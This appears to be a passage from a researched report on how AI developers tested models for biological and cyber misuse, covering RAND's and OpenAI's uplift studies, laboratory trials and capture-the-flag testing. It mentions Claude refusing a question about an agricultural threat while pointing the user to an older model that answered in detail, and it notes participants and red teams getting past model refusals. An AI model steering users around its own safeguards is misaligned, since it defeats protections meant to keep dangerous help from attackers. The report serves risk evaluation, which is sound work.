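A rubric about one path to one kind of weapon could miss other ways of doing harm with biology. Gryphon's later workshops for Anthropic addressed this gap, so that Anthropic could train its models not to assist with a wider range of misuses. More than 20 experts discussed dangerous scenarios and, for each one, the knowledge that people now lack to carry it out but might get from a future model.

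Besides epidemics, the scenarios included the collapse of an ecosystem, damage to the quality of life of an ethnic minority, and an attack on the industries that depend on biology. Others involved people breaking into or disrupting laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, or reconstructing passages removed from sensitive scientific papers. Several of these scenarios would kill nobody directly, so a test that counted only potential deaths would overlook them.

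It is unclear how much of this wider list Anthropic used. Casagrande said in December 2023 that the information "will be used", and Anthropic's later tests concentrated on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. One clue comes from Kevin Esvelt, who told The New York Times that Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to refuse discussion of a particular agricultural threat. When the newspaper asked about the same microbe, Claude refused but suggested switching to an older version, which answered in detail. Anthropic said this was intentional because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. The newspaper reports that Esvelt has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI but does not say when.

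By October 2023 Gryphon was using the approach with other clients, which Rush lists as three leading model developers, the US government and the government of another G7 country. The firm was preparing panels of questions for these clients to assess current models and predict future ones. It was also preparing "Red Lines", ability levels at which a model's risks would probably outweigh its benefits to science and society. These resemble the capability thresholds that developers were then starting to write into their rules.

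### The protections that followed

Anthropic says it changed Claude's training to make the model better at distinguishing harmful from harmless uses of biology, using constitutional AI, its method of training a model to follow written principles. It also added classifiers, which are programs that detect and filter dangerous content, and systems to identify and stop users who break its rules. The training changes and filters were in the public version of Claude by the end of July 2023.

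An attacker who needs several answers is easier to stop. If a filter stopped half of all dangerous answers and an attacker needed seven, fewer than 1% of attackers would get all seven, each on the first attempt. But attackers can rephrase a question as easily as testers can repeat it, and a filter that stops 90% of attempts still has a 65% chance of letting through at least one of ten. Filters therefore work better when the developer also notices repeated attempts and closes the account, which Anthropic said in 2024 it might do.

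Anthropic wrote that the training changes "meaningfully reduce harmful outputs" but gave no figures. Better evidence came from the Claude 3 trial that found a slight gain from the model without safeguards. Another group in that trial used the version with safeguards, and they were neither more accurate nor faster than people with internet search only. The safeguards of March 2024 therefore seem to have removed that slight gain, at least for those participants and questions. The trial does not show how well the safeguards would have worked against someone skilled at bypassing them.

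Anthropic has since also had to use its monitoring against suspicious work by scientists. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* says the company reported in September 2026 that it had banned accounts after researchers tried to use Claude for work that could have aided the development of biological weapons. These protections did not cover other developers' models. Amodei had acknowledged in 2023 that attackers might build their own model, steal one, or adapt an openly released one. Anthropic briefed other laboratories on its findings and began a pilot program for sharing risks and remedies with them.

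### A box of test tubes at the White House

Casagrande took his findings to the US government before the project was over. In April 2023 he carried a small black box into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing, according to officials who were there and whose recollections appear in Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024). Casagrande called this a stunt. The box was slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube and held a dozen test tubes, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024). The tubes contained made-to-order pieces of synthetic DNA, which a skilled person might have assembled into a dangerous pathogen.

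Two accounts name different chatbots behind the box of tubes taken to the White House. Bloomberg reported that Claude had suggested the pathogen and given tips on buying the materials, in a passage quoted by the chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2024) in *Biological weapons from AI?*. Anthropic had left Casagrande free to brief the government, and he turned to Esvelt to buy the DNA. The New York Times reported in 2026 that Esvelt had asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. ChatGPT gave accurate instructions and listed raw materials to buy, and Esvelt packed the tubes into a box that a colleague took to the White House.

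In both accounts, Esvelt obtained the DNA and someone else presented it. The accounts could both be true if Gryphon's team got the idea from Claude and Esvelt then used ChatGPT to work out the details, but that is a guess, and it remains unclear which company's product produced the instructions. This matters because Anthropic was paying for the tests of Claude, while a demonstration with ChatGPT would have been better evidence about OpenAI's protections than about Gryphon's project.

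The blogger Chemjobber was not impressed by the box or the officials' reaction. Synthetic DNA is not a virus, and Chemjobber wrote that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak. In the blogger's view, someone who wanted to make a weapon would learn more from a university library than from a chatbot. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, made a similar point to The New York Times, comparing building a working virus from its parts to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together.

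The objection is largely right. The tubes were harmless without expert laboratory work, and nobody in the room tested whether a beginner could do that work. There was also no comparison with someone who had tried to choose and buy the same materials using a search engine. If Esvelt ordered under his own name, his post at MIT would have made him an easy customer to approve. The box did show that a chatbot's shopping list could correspond to real products and that at least one buyer could get them, which concerns the sale of synthetic DNA as much as AI.

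The box succeeded in getting attention. Bloomberg's reporter, Riley Griffin, describes these early briefings as the start of a large government effort on biological risk. President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, but many other people were pressing the White House on the subject by then, and the briefing's influence on the order is impossible to measure. Amodei had told the Senate in July that the officials and private research institutes Anthropic had recently briefed all found the results "disquieting". The model described to them had extensive knowledge but was often wrong, and no one had yet published a controlled test of whether it would help an attacker.

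## Did controlled studies show that the models would help an attacker?

The earliest controlled studies found no clear benefit to an attacker, but they were too small to rule one out. RAND ran its exercise in the summer of 2023, and OpenAI published a study with Gryphon in January 2024. Both compared people who had a model and the internet with people who had only the internet. Gryphon's earlier work on Claude did not include this comparison. Trials of stronger models in 2025 and 2026 found large gains in some written tasks and much smaller gains in laboratory work.

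### RAND's fifteen teams

Mouton and colleagues at RAND asked teams of three to play attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. The four scenarios featured a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company helping one side in a war. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had LLM A, and one also had LLM B. The researchers assigned these 12 main teams at random.

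The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member, or 240 hours for each plan. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone who knew biology, and someone who knew language models. The briefing packet included advice on getting past a model's refusals.

Eight judges, four for biology and four for security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Two of the judges worked at RAND and two had ties to Gryphon. They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and scored again. RAND multiplied each plan's biological and operational scores and took the square root, so that a high score on one could not make up for a very low score on the other. For example, one team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology. RAND's method gave it 2.37, while an ordinary average would have given it 2.88.

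Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 for viability, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. This difference was not statistically significant. If the models made no difference at all, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64), and the usual threshold for significance is below 5%. The judges rated none of the plans satisfactory.

RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, but its results support only a weaker conclusion. The 95% confidence range implied by those results runs from 1.2 points worse with the models to 0.8 points better, and an improvement of 0.8 would have raised the average plan's score by almost a quarter. RAND says the exercise could have detected a change of about one point, but it would have missed a true effect of that size about half the time, because an observed gap only becomes statistically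 significant at roughly one point.

Differences between the teams also affected scores far more than access to a model did. RAND gave three extra teams the scenario about destabilising a region. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and the third was skilled at getting past models' refusals. The skilled team scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams, while an inexperienced team with the same model scored 1.25, the lowest. The comparison somewhat favours the skilled team, because only four judges marked its plan and it skipped the two-day meeting that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. RAND found that the skilled team's biology score came mainly from careful reading of published research, not from the model.

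The models also still had their usual protections. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. LLM B refused less often, but its users spent time checking its answers. The result therefore applies to those models with their protections in place, and RAND acknowledges that it did not test an unrestricted model.

In a preliminary report in October 2023, before it had published any scores, RAND said that models might help plan an attack. The transcripts contained troubling answers, but by January 2024 RAND had concluded that these generally repeated what was already online. Red teaming alone would have left a more alarming impression.

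### Why Casagrande told senators something different

On December 6, 2023, between RAND's two reports, Casagrande told senators that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than teams without one. He said the teams did not differ significantly on the scientific side. He called the finding preliminary because so few teams had taken part.

RAND's final figures only partly support his view. Teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher for operations than teams with only the internet, but the p-value was 0.14. Teams with LLM B scored 0.25 points lower. The gain for the two models together was 0.31 points, with a p-value of 0.41. RAND also checked the chat logs and found no conclusive evidence that LLM A had supplied the knowledge behind its teams' higher scores.

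Neither Casagrande nor RAND explains the discrepancy. He may have been thinking of LLM A alone, seen scores from before the judges' meeting, or meant "significantly" in its everyday sense. Using the published scores to compare each LLM A team with the internet-only team in the same scenario gives a p-value of about 0.10, which is still not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that one of the two models helped with logistics.

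### OpenAI's study with Gryphon

OpenAI gave participants short tasks with known answers, whereas RAND had asked for long, open-ended plans. Half of the 50 experts and half of the 50 students, chosen at random, had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks: choosing a threat, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody would learn the whole route to one weapon.

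Participants had five hours, and most needed about three. That is far less than RAND's 240 hours per plan, but OpenAI had results from 100 people to compare, while RAND had 12 main plans.

The work was divided as follows.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Writing the five tasks and the marking rubrics | Gryphon |
| Ethics review and informed consent | Gryphon |
| Training the participants | Gryphon, with OpenAI's material on how to use language models |
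| Supplying the models and secure servers | OpenAI |
| Marking the answers | A Gryphon virologist, with checks by a second outside expert and OpenAI's automatic grader |
| Writing the paper | OpenAI staff and Casagrande |

OpenAI could run the study itself, but it relied on Gryphon to decide what counted as a dangerous answer. The human graders didn't know which participants had used GPT-4.

On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. (RAND's figure for LLM A is also 0.88, by coincidence.) Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI suspects that some of the gain in completeness arose because models tend to write long answers, while a person searching the web may find a detail without writing it down. GPT-4 did not make participants faster or more inventive, and they found the tasks no easier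 with it.

The study can't show that GPT-4 helps experts more than beginners, although its figures might suggest it. Only the experts had an unrestricted model. The students used the ordinary version, which refused some requests, and they spent some of their time trying to get around its protections. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. Nobody tested what a real beginner could do with an unrestricted model.

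### How a correction can hide an effect

None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. Researchers make this correction because each additional test is another chance for a false alarm. If a model has no effect, a single test at the usual significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

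OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With ten tests, each needs a p-value of 0.005 or lower, instead of 0.05. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but makes real effects easier to miss. The last column below shows the chance of missing an effect that a single uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm without correction | Limit for each test after correction | Chance of missing the real effect in a given test after correction |
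|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 54% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.001 | 73% |

OpenAI scored two groups of participants on five tasks using five measures, which makes 50 possible tests. It corrected for multiple tests but does not say how many it counted. Each comparison was also between groups of only 25 people. For one uncorrected test to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit, the average person with GPT-4 would have had to outscore about 76% of the people without it. With a correction for 50 tests, that figure rises to about 87%. OpenAI says that its study could detect only very large effects.

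### The argument over a footnote

OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its paper that the difference would have been statistically significant if the company had looked only at total accuracy and made no correction. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, cited the footnote and argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a model makes people more accurate, and should have run one test to answer it. He also pointed out that a small study without a significant result does not prove there is no effect.

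Marcus was right that total accuracy was the natural outcome to test. But OpenAI measured five outcomes, found no benefit in three, and does not report choosing total accuracy as its main outcome before seeing the data. Choosing it afterwards would be a mild form of the selection that the correction guards against. Marcus himself called for a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test, which would have settled the question.

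Some of his other arguments were weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least eight out of ten with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent like coin tosses. If chance had put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, they would probably have done better on every task. He also pointed out that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score on the preparation task, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a result at least that favourable to it would still occur about 17% of the time.

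In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) objected to the conclusions of both studies because neither had measured the risk of an actual attack. RAND had tested whether people could write a plan, and OpenAI had tested whether they could find information. Walsh also criticised OpenAI's marking. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones, and would score about the same as someone who knew nothing. OpenAI marked this way because an early mistake would make the later steps fail in practice. This method makes sense for predicting success, but it hides how much a person has learned.

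OpenAI had already conceded much of the critics' argument. It wrote that GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information" about biological threats, and that standard statistics are poorly suited to this kind of study. OpenAI wanted the test to be a tripwire that would warn it before a model became dangerous. Most statistical methods try to avoid false positives, but for a tripwire a false negative may be much worse.

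If releasing a dangerous model without extra protections would do a hundred times as much harm as needlessly protecting a harmless one, it would be worth adding the protections whenever the chance of danger was above about 1%. A developer that waited for a statistically significant result would usually wait too long, especially if its study was small. Stronger filters also block legitimate biologists, which is a reason to compare the harms of both mistakes openly. Testing for a p-value below 0.05 does not make that comparison. Anthropic followed the same logic when it added precautionary protections to Claude Opus 4.

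Later researchers have not agreed on a standard. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them from Amazon, kept the Bonferroni correction in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* and also required a gain of at least 10% of the scale. OpenAI's 0.88-point gain for experts would have fallen just short of that threshold, even without the correction.

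### The tacit-knowledge objection

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that a model cannot replace hands-on laboratory experience. Her objection would hold even if every written answer were perfect. A protocol may say to stop a reaction when the liquid looks right, but a beginner doesn't know what "right" looks like. Anthropic divides such knowledge into skills that are hard to put into words and tips that laboratories pass on but never write down. People normally learn both by working beside someone experienced. In November 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar point about RAND's preliminary report, according to DailyAI. He wrote that a model might save some time over a search engine, but the user would still have to do the hard work in the laboratory.

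The objection has some historical support. Mouton and colleagues count only 36 biological attacks among some 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. OpenAI was surprised by how easily its participants found detailed instructions online. If attackers lacked only instructions, biological attacks should have become more common as the internet grew. OpenAI concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to be the obstacle.

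However, attacks may be rare for other reasons, such as a lack of people who want to commit them. And a beginner who can ask a model what went wrong after each failed attempt may need less help from a mentor. Researchers can test the objection, because if it is right, models should improve people's written answers far more than their lab results.

### Virology questions and written plans

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the written test that comes closest to measuring tacit knowledge. It uses text and images to ask about problems that arise in virology experiments, and compares models with scientists answering questions in their own specialities. Claude eventually outscored these scientists, which counts against the objection because troubleshooting is a form of tacit knowledge. But experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a beginner in the lab may not notice that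 something has gone wrong or know how to describe it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested whether beginners could draw on the models' knowledge. On SecureBio's test, novices with only the internet averaged 5.1%, and those who also had models averaged 27.7%. Across all the tests, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The gain was statistically significant, but novices with models still got most answers wrong. On one test of long written answers in virology, the models gave no benefit.

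In Anthropic's trials of written weapon plans, participants had up to two days, and biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Scores rose from 25% to 63% with Claude Opus 4, a gain of 38 percentage points, whereas the experts in OpenAI's study gained about nine. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the tasks and participants differed and Anthropic's groups were small. But the difference is large and fits the other evidence that models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025.

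In Amazon's much larger trial, Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with limited scientific training, 139 of them for the biological scenario. Some planned with only the internet, some used a model from the start, and some used it only to revise a plan they had already written. Experts who did not know which plans had involved a model rated the instruction in 19% of the assisted biological plans as equal to an expert's. But the model produced "material uplift" only for radiological weapons, not in biology. Amazon says it added protections and retested the model before wider release.

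Amazon's rule was demanding because it required a gain, on at least one measure, that was large enough and passed the corrected test for both new and revised plans. It gives few false alarms but could miss a moderate effect. The model Amazon tested may also have been weaker than Claude Opus 4 at this work, or the internet-only group may have been better at it. Nobody has given the same participants both models, so the reason the results differ is unknown.

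Some developers have also begun to change the comparison by testing a new model against an existing one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned with either Reflection's Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant. This design measures how much danger a new model adds when others are already available. That is a reasonable thing to measure for a company deciding on a release, but each new model could add very little danger while the total keeps growing.

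### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of the tacit-knowledge objection, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with 39 sessions of four hours each. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology.

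The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, helped pay for the trial, and Anthropic co-sponsored it through the forum. The other funders were Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, and the Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues say that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

Participants worked with harmless materials on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no teaching, and had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves.

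Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%; p = 0.759). Hong and colleagues had registered this as their main outcome in advance, much as Marcus had recommended to OpenAI. But so few people succeeded that the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The rest of the results were more favourable to the models. In the group with models, 68.8% of participants grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The p-value for the difference in success rates was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among people who attended nearly every session, it was 0.025. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four separate tasks, because each concerned a different skill. A Bonferroni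 correction would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, and neither result would have been significant.

The group with models also got further through the tasks, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

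These results support part of the objection. Models that beat specialists on written tests did not make beginners competent virologists in eight weeks. Both groups named YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. During the trial, people with models lost some faith in them, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

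But the objection does not explain all the failures. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those are errors of written knowledge, which a better model could correct. And more than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells without a teacher, although specialists had thought people needed a mentor to learn this. Anthropic's eight-person pilot had given an early sign of this. Hong and colleagues describe the success rate in growing cells as much higher than anticipated, but they had assumed 53% when they planned the trial and observed 55.3%.

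The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain suspicious materials or join the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in that they could not study outside the sessions. A determined attacker might also use the models better, since 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

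### Did the early tests predict the later results?

The early tests predicted how models would perform on written tasks better than they predicted what people would do with the models in a laboratory. Gryphon found that newer versions of Claude answered more questions correctly, an early sign of the higher scores of 2025. In December 2023, Casagrande suggested that errors were holding the teams in RAND's exercise back on the science, and the written trials of better models broadly support him. RAND made no forecast. It said only that planning was beyond the models of the time and that it had not measured by how much.

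OpenAI's study was a poor guide to the size of later gains, but its remark about laboratory skill held up well. The GPT-4 testers' claim that the model could save hours of research is harder to judge. OpenAI found no time saved in its controlled study, but each task took only 20 to 30 minutes, so the study could not have shown a saving of hours.

Nobody in 2023 had a test that could have predicted the laboratory results, and even in 2025 forecasters predicted them poorly. Hong and colleagues based their plans on pilot simulations, and subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted the results in a separate survey. The table compares the share of participants expected to complete all three core tasks with the share who did.

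| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Both sets of forecasts overestimated how well the beginners would do and how much the models would help them. In both, models more than doubled the success rate, roughly what a reader of the written tests might have assumed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, likewise suggests that models may help much more with analysis on a computer than with physical laboratory work.

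The models tested in the laboratory study are now old. Participants mostly used systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the seventh week. According to the same review, current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus from synthetic DNA, though a beginner might not be able to follow the guidance. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

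## Who supplied the knowledge of cyberattacks?

OpenAI brought in outsiders for its first tests of whether GPT-4 could help hackers, as it did for its biology tests. Developers later relied on their own staff far more for cyber tests than for biology tests, but they still went to a firm called Pattern Labs for many of the harder cyber tests.

### What the GPT-4 testers found

Lauren Kahn, the Council on Foreign Relations researcher who asked GPT-4 about cyberattacks on military systems, told Murgia that she "wasn't expecting it to be quite such a detailed how-to". The cybersecurity specialists OpenAI contracted found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in a program if the code was short enough for the model to read at once. But it was bad at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of such flaws. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was no better than existing tools at scouting a target,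 breaking in or moving through a network, and worse than them at finding new flaws.

Both accounts can be right, because Kahn was struck by how detailed the instructions were, while the contractors tested whether the model could produce an attack.

Other testers tried using GPT-4 for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. The model struggled to list suitable targets or use recent news, but it wrote realistic messages when a tester supplied background on the target. One tester used it to draft emails aimed at a company's employees. In early 2023, the model was therefore more useful for writing fraudulent messages than for producing working hacking code. OpenAI trained it to refuse malicious requests and expanded its monitoring, but published no scores for any of this work.

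### How a cyber test works

The most common test is capture the flag, a type of puzzle from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a string of text, the flag, in a practice system with deliberate weaknesses, and contestants break in to find it. To test a model, engineers connect it to a program that carries out its commands and returns the results. The model keeps trying until it finds the flag or reaches a limit, which was 30 commands in Google DeepMind's tests for *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). Software checks whether the flag has appeared.

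A puzzle of this kind often covers a single machine or a single flaw. A simulated network, or cyber range, is closer to a real attack because the model has to explore many machines and combine several steps. Anthropic worked with Carnegie Mellon University on networks of about 50 machines. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that models could not get through these networks on their own, but that with a set of tools written by cybersecurity researchers, they carried out an attack similar to a well-known theft of personal data. Andrew White's chemistry test had also shown that a model tested without tools can look safer than it is.

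Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people with a task. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta recruited 62 of its own employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half with other technical backgrounds. They spent an hour on a simulated attack with only a search engine, then another hour with both the search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), neither group did significantly better with the model.

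Everyone used the model second, after an hour of practice that should have made the model look more helpful than it was, so the lack of a clear gain is a little more convincing. But fatigue or a harder second challenge could have hidden a benefit, and a modest benefit is easy to miss with groups of 31.

Other tests measure whether a model is willing to help with attacks. Meta's *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) used 1,000 requests for such help, and software judged the answers. Meta's researchers checked 465 answers by hand and found that the software had caught 84% of those that would help an attacker, and that 94% of the answers it flagged were helpful. Models that were better at coding complied more often. The test reveals little about ability, because a model that refuses may still be able to help.

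### Who built the early tests

The table covers the main tests of 2023 and 2024, and two from early 2025 that identify a builder the earlier records leave out.

| Developer and date of report | Test | Who built it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Expert probing of GPT-4 | Unnamed outside contractors |
| Google DeepMind, December 2023 | Capture-the-flag puzzles; spotting flaws in code | Unclear |
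| Meta, December 2023 | 1,000 requests for help with attacks | Meta's Purple Llama team |
| Anthropic, March 2024 | Six classes of expert tasks | Not stated; unnamed experts reviewed the results |
| Meta, summer 2024 | Study of 62 people | Meta |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | 172 capture-the-flag puzzles | Hacking competitions supplied the puzzles; OpenAI names no outside firm |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Puzzles graded by difficulty | Anthropic and Pattern Labs |
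| Google DeepMind, March 2025 | 50 unpublished challenges | Pattern Labs, with Google choosing what to test |

Meta is the clearest case of a company supplying its own knowledge of cyberattacks for its tests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, credits the whole CyberSecEval series to Meta's Purple Llama team. OpenAI may have done the same. Its report on GPT-4o says that it designed the biology questions with Gryphon because of the firm's expertise, but credits nobody outside the company for the cyber tests.

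Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* names Deloitte and SecureBio in its discussion of biology, but its text on cyber refers only to "expert partners". Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, says that it was those partners and that it designed, carried out and analysed the tests. Anthropic released the model in February 2025, so some of the work probably took place in 2024. It is unknown whether Irregular worked for Anthropic before that.

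In Anthropic's early biology project, Gryphon's experts helped with the threat model as well as the questions. For Google's cyber tests, Rodriguez and colleagues built the threat model from Google's own records. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with reports on real breaches from Mandiant, a security company that Google had bought in 2022. They then picked seven common types of attack and identified the steps that required the most time or skill. To test those steps, they chose challenges from Pattern Labs, the contractor that supplied the practice systems.

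In September 2023 the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the forerunner of UK AISI, announced a collaboration with Trail of Bits, an American security firm, under Heidy Khlaaf. She had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI. Her career shows that expertise also moved out of the developers. It is unknown whether Trail of Bits tested models for a developer in these years. By November 2024 UK AISI was running its own cyber tests on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

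### From high-school puzzles to real software

OpenAI's test of GPT-4o is a good example of the early method. It used 172 puzzles from high-school, university and professional competitions, covering websites, cryptography, attacks on remote machines, and working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-4o had a standard set of security tools, up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt, and ten attempts at each puzzle. It solved 19% of the high-school puzzles, none of the university ones and 1% of the professional ones, which is one or two puzzles. The model often started with a sensible approach but failed to change it when it didn't work. OpenAI rated the model's cyber risk as low.

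Allowing ten attempts is more realistic for cyberattacks than for biology, because a hacker who gets into a system usually knows at once. The method can still exaggerate the danger, because a real defender might notice the failed attempts.

Scores then rose quickly. Within a year, Anthropic's models went from solving about 5% of Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles, to solving about a third. In early 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 Pattern Labs challenges, including one of the 12 hard ones. On OpenAI's puzzles, the score rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. These figures show a general trend, but they can't be compared directly across the different sets of puzzles.

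The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a similar change, with models succeeding at under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. That year, a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that would require up to ten years of experience.

By 2026 many of the older tests had become too easy. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench puzzles Anthropic gave it, in all ten trials. Anthropic says no public test of writing exploits was hard enough to measure the model when it came out, so the company had it look for unknown flaws in real software instead. Academic researchers soon worked with Anthropic to produce two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. In March 2026, OpenAI released its first general-purpose model with the protections it requires for "High" cyber capability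 (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

### Why developers could do more of this themselves

Software companies already employ people who know how to attack computers, because they have to defend their own systems. Meta found 31 such experts among employees who volunteered for a study. OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable reason to employ virologists. Anthropic has also built up its own Frontier Red Team, which entered Claude in hacking competitions for humans during 2025. Anthropic reports that Claude often finished in the top quarter but fell behind the best teams on the hardest problems. The competitions gave the company ready-made tests and human scores for comparison, which did not exist for biological weapons.

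Marking is also much faster. A program can check the 1,720 results from ten attempts at each of 172 puzzles almost instantly. Experts would have needed about 430 to 720 hours at 15 to 25 minutes per answer, the pace that Gryphon's hours might have allowed. Results from a practice system are also more direct evidence, because a model that captures a flag has broken into something. When a model writes a good protocol for growing a virus, it has only produced text, and nobody can safely test the whole biological process.

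Much of the knowledge is also public. Meta took its ten categories of attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a free catalogue of methods that attackers have used in real incidents. It then published its own tests for anyone to use, while Gryphon and Anthropic kept their biology questions private. But published puzzles and their solutions may end up in a model's training data, so a high score can reflect memory instead of skill. To rule this out, Anthropic wrote additional puzzles and Google used unpublished ones from Pattern Labs.

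### The skills that were still scarce

Many people have basic hacking skills, but few can find a serious flaw that nobody else has noticed. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that this can take an expert months. Writing a test at that level requires similar skill, as well as knowing how to get the best out of a model and how to interpret its scores. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* uses this combination of skills as a selling point. A company's security team may have the hacking skill but be busy protecting the company.

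Automatic marking doesn't remove the need for judgement either, because a score alone may not show how much a model relied on hints. In March 2024 Claude 3 succeeded 30% of the time on one expert task. Anthropic treated a 20% success rate in at least two classes of task as a warning sign. Expert advisers read the transcripts and were not worried, because the model had needed substantial hints and the task assumed that an attacker had already reached the difficult last step. Without hints, the model made no meaningful progress on any of the tests, but with detailed hints it often wrote an attack program that needed only a few corrections.

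Choosing what to test takes expertise too. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded at about 6% of Google's tasks on exploiting flaws but at 40% of those on avoiding detection and attribution. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that most cyber tests neglect skill at avoiding detection and attribution. A developer that relied only on competition puzzles might have missed what its model did best.

Developers kept buying outside help even as their own teams grew. Pattern Labs tested Claude Opus 4 on puzzles and simulated networks, according to Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025). Irregular also tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025. In its report on GPT-5.2-Codex that December, OpenAI listed Irregular's results alongside those from its own puzzles and simulated network. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that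 Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, so investors evidently did not expect developers to do all of this work themselves.

Scarce skill only partly explains this demand. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that partners offer more varied tests than it could build alone and an independent view of its models. In the same post, Anthropic dates its first cyber tests to February 2025, although it had reported the Claude 3 tests eleven months earlier. The company may have been counting only its tests on published benchmarks.

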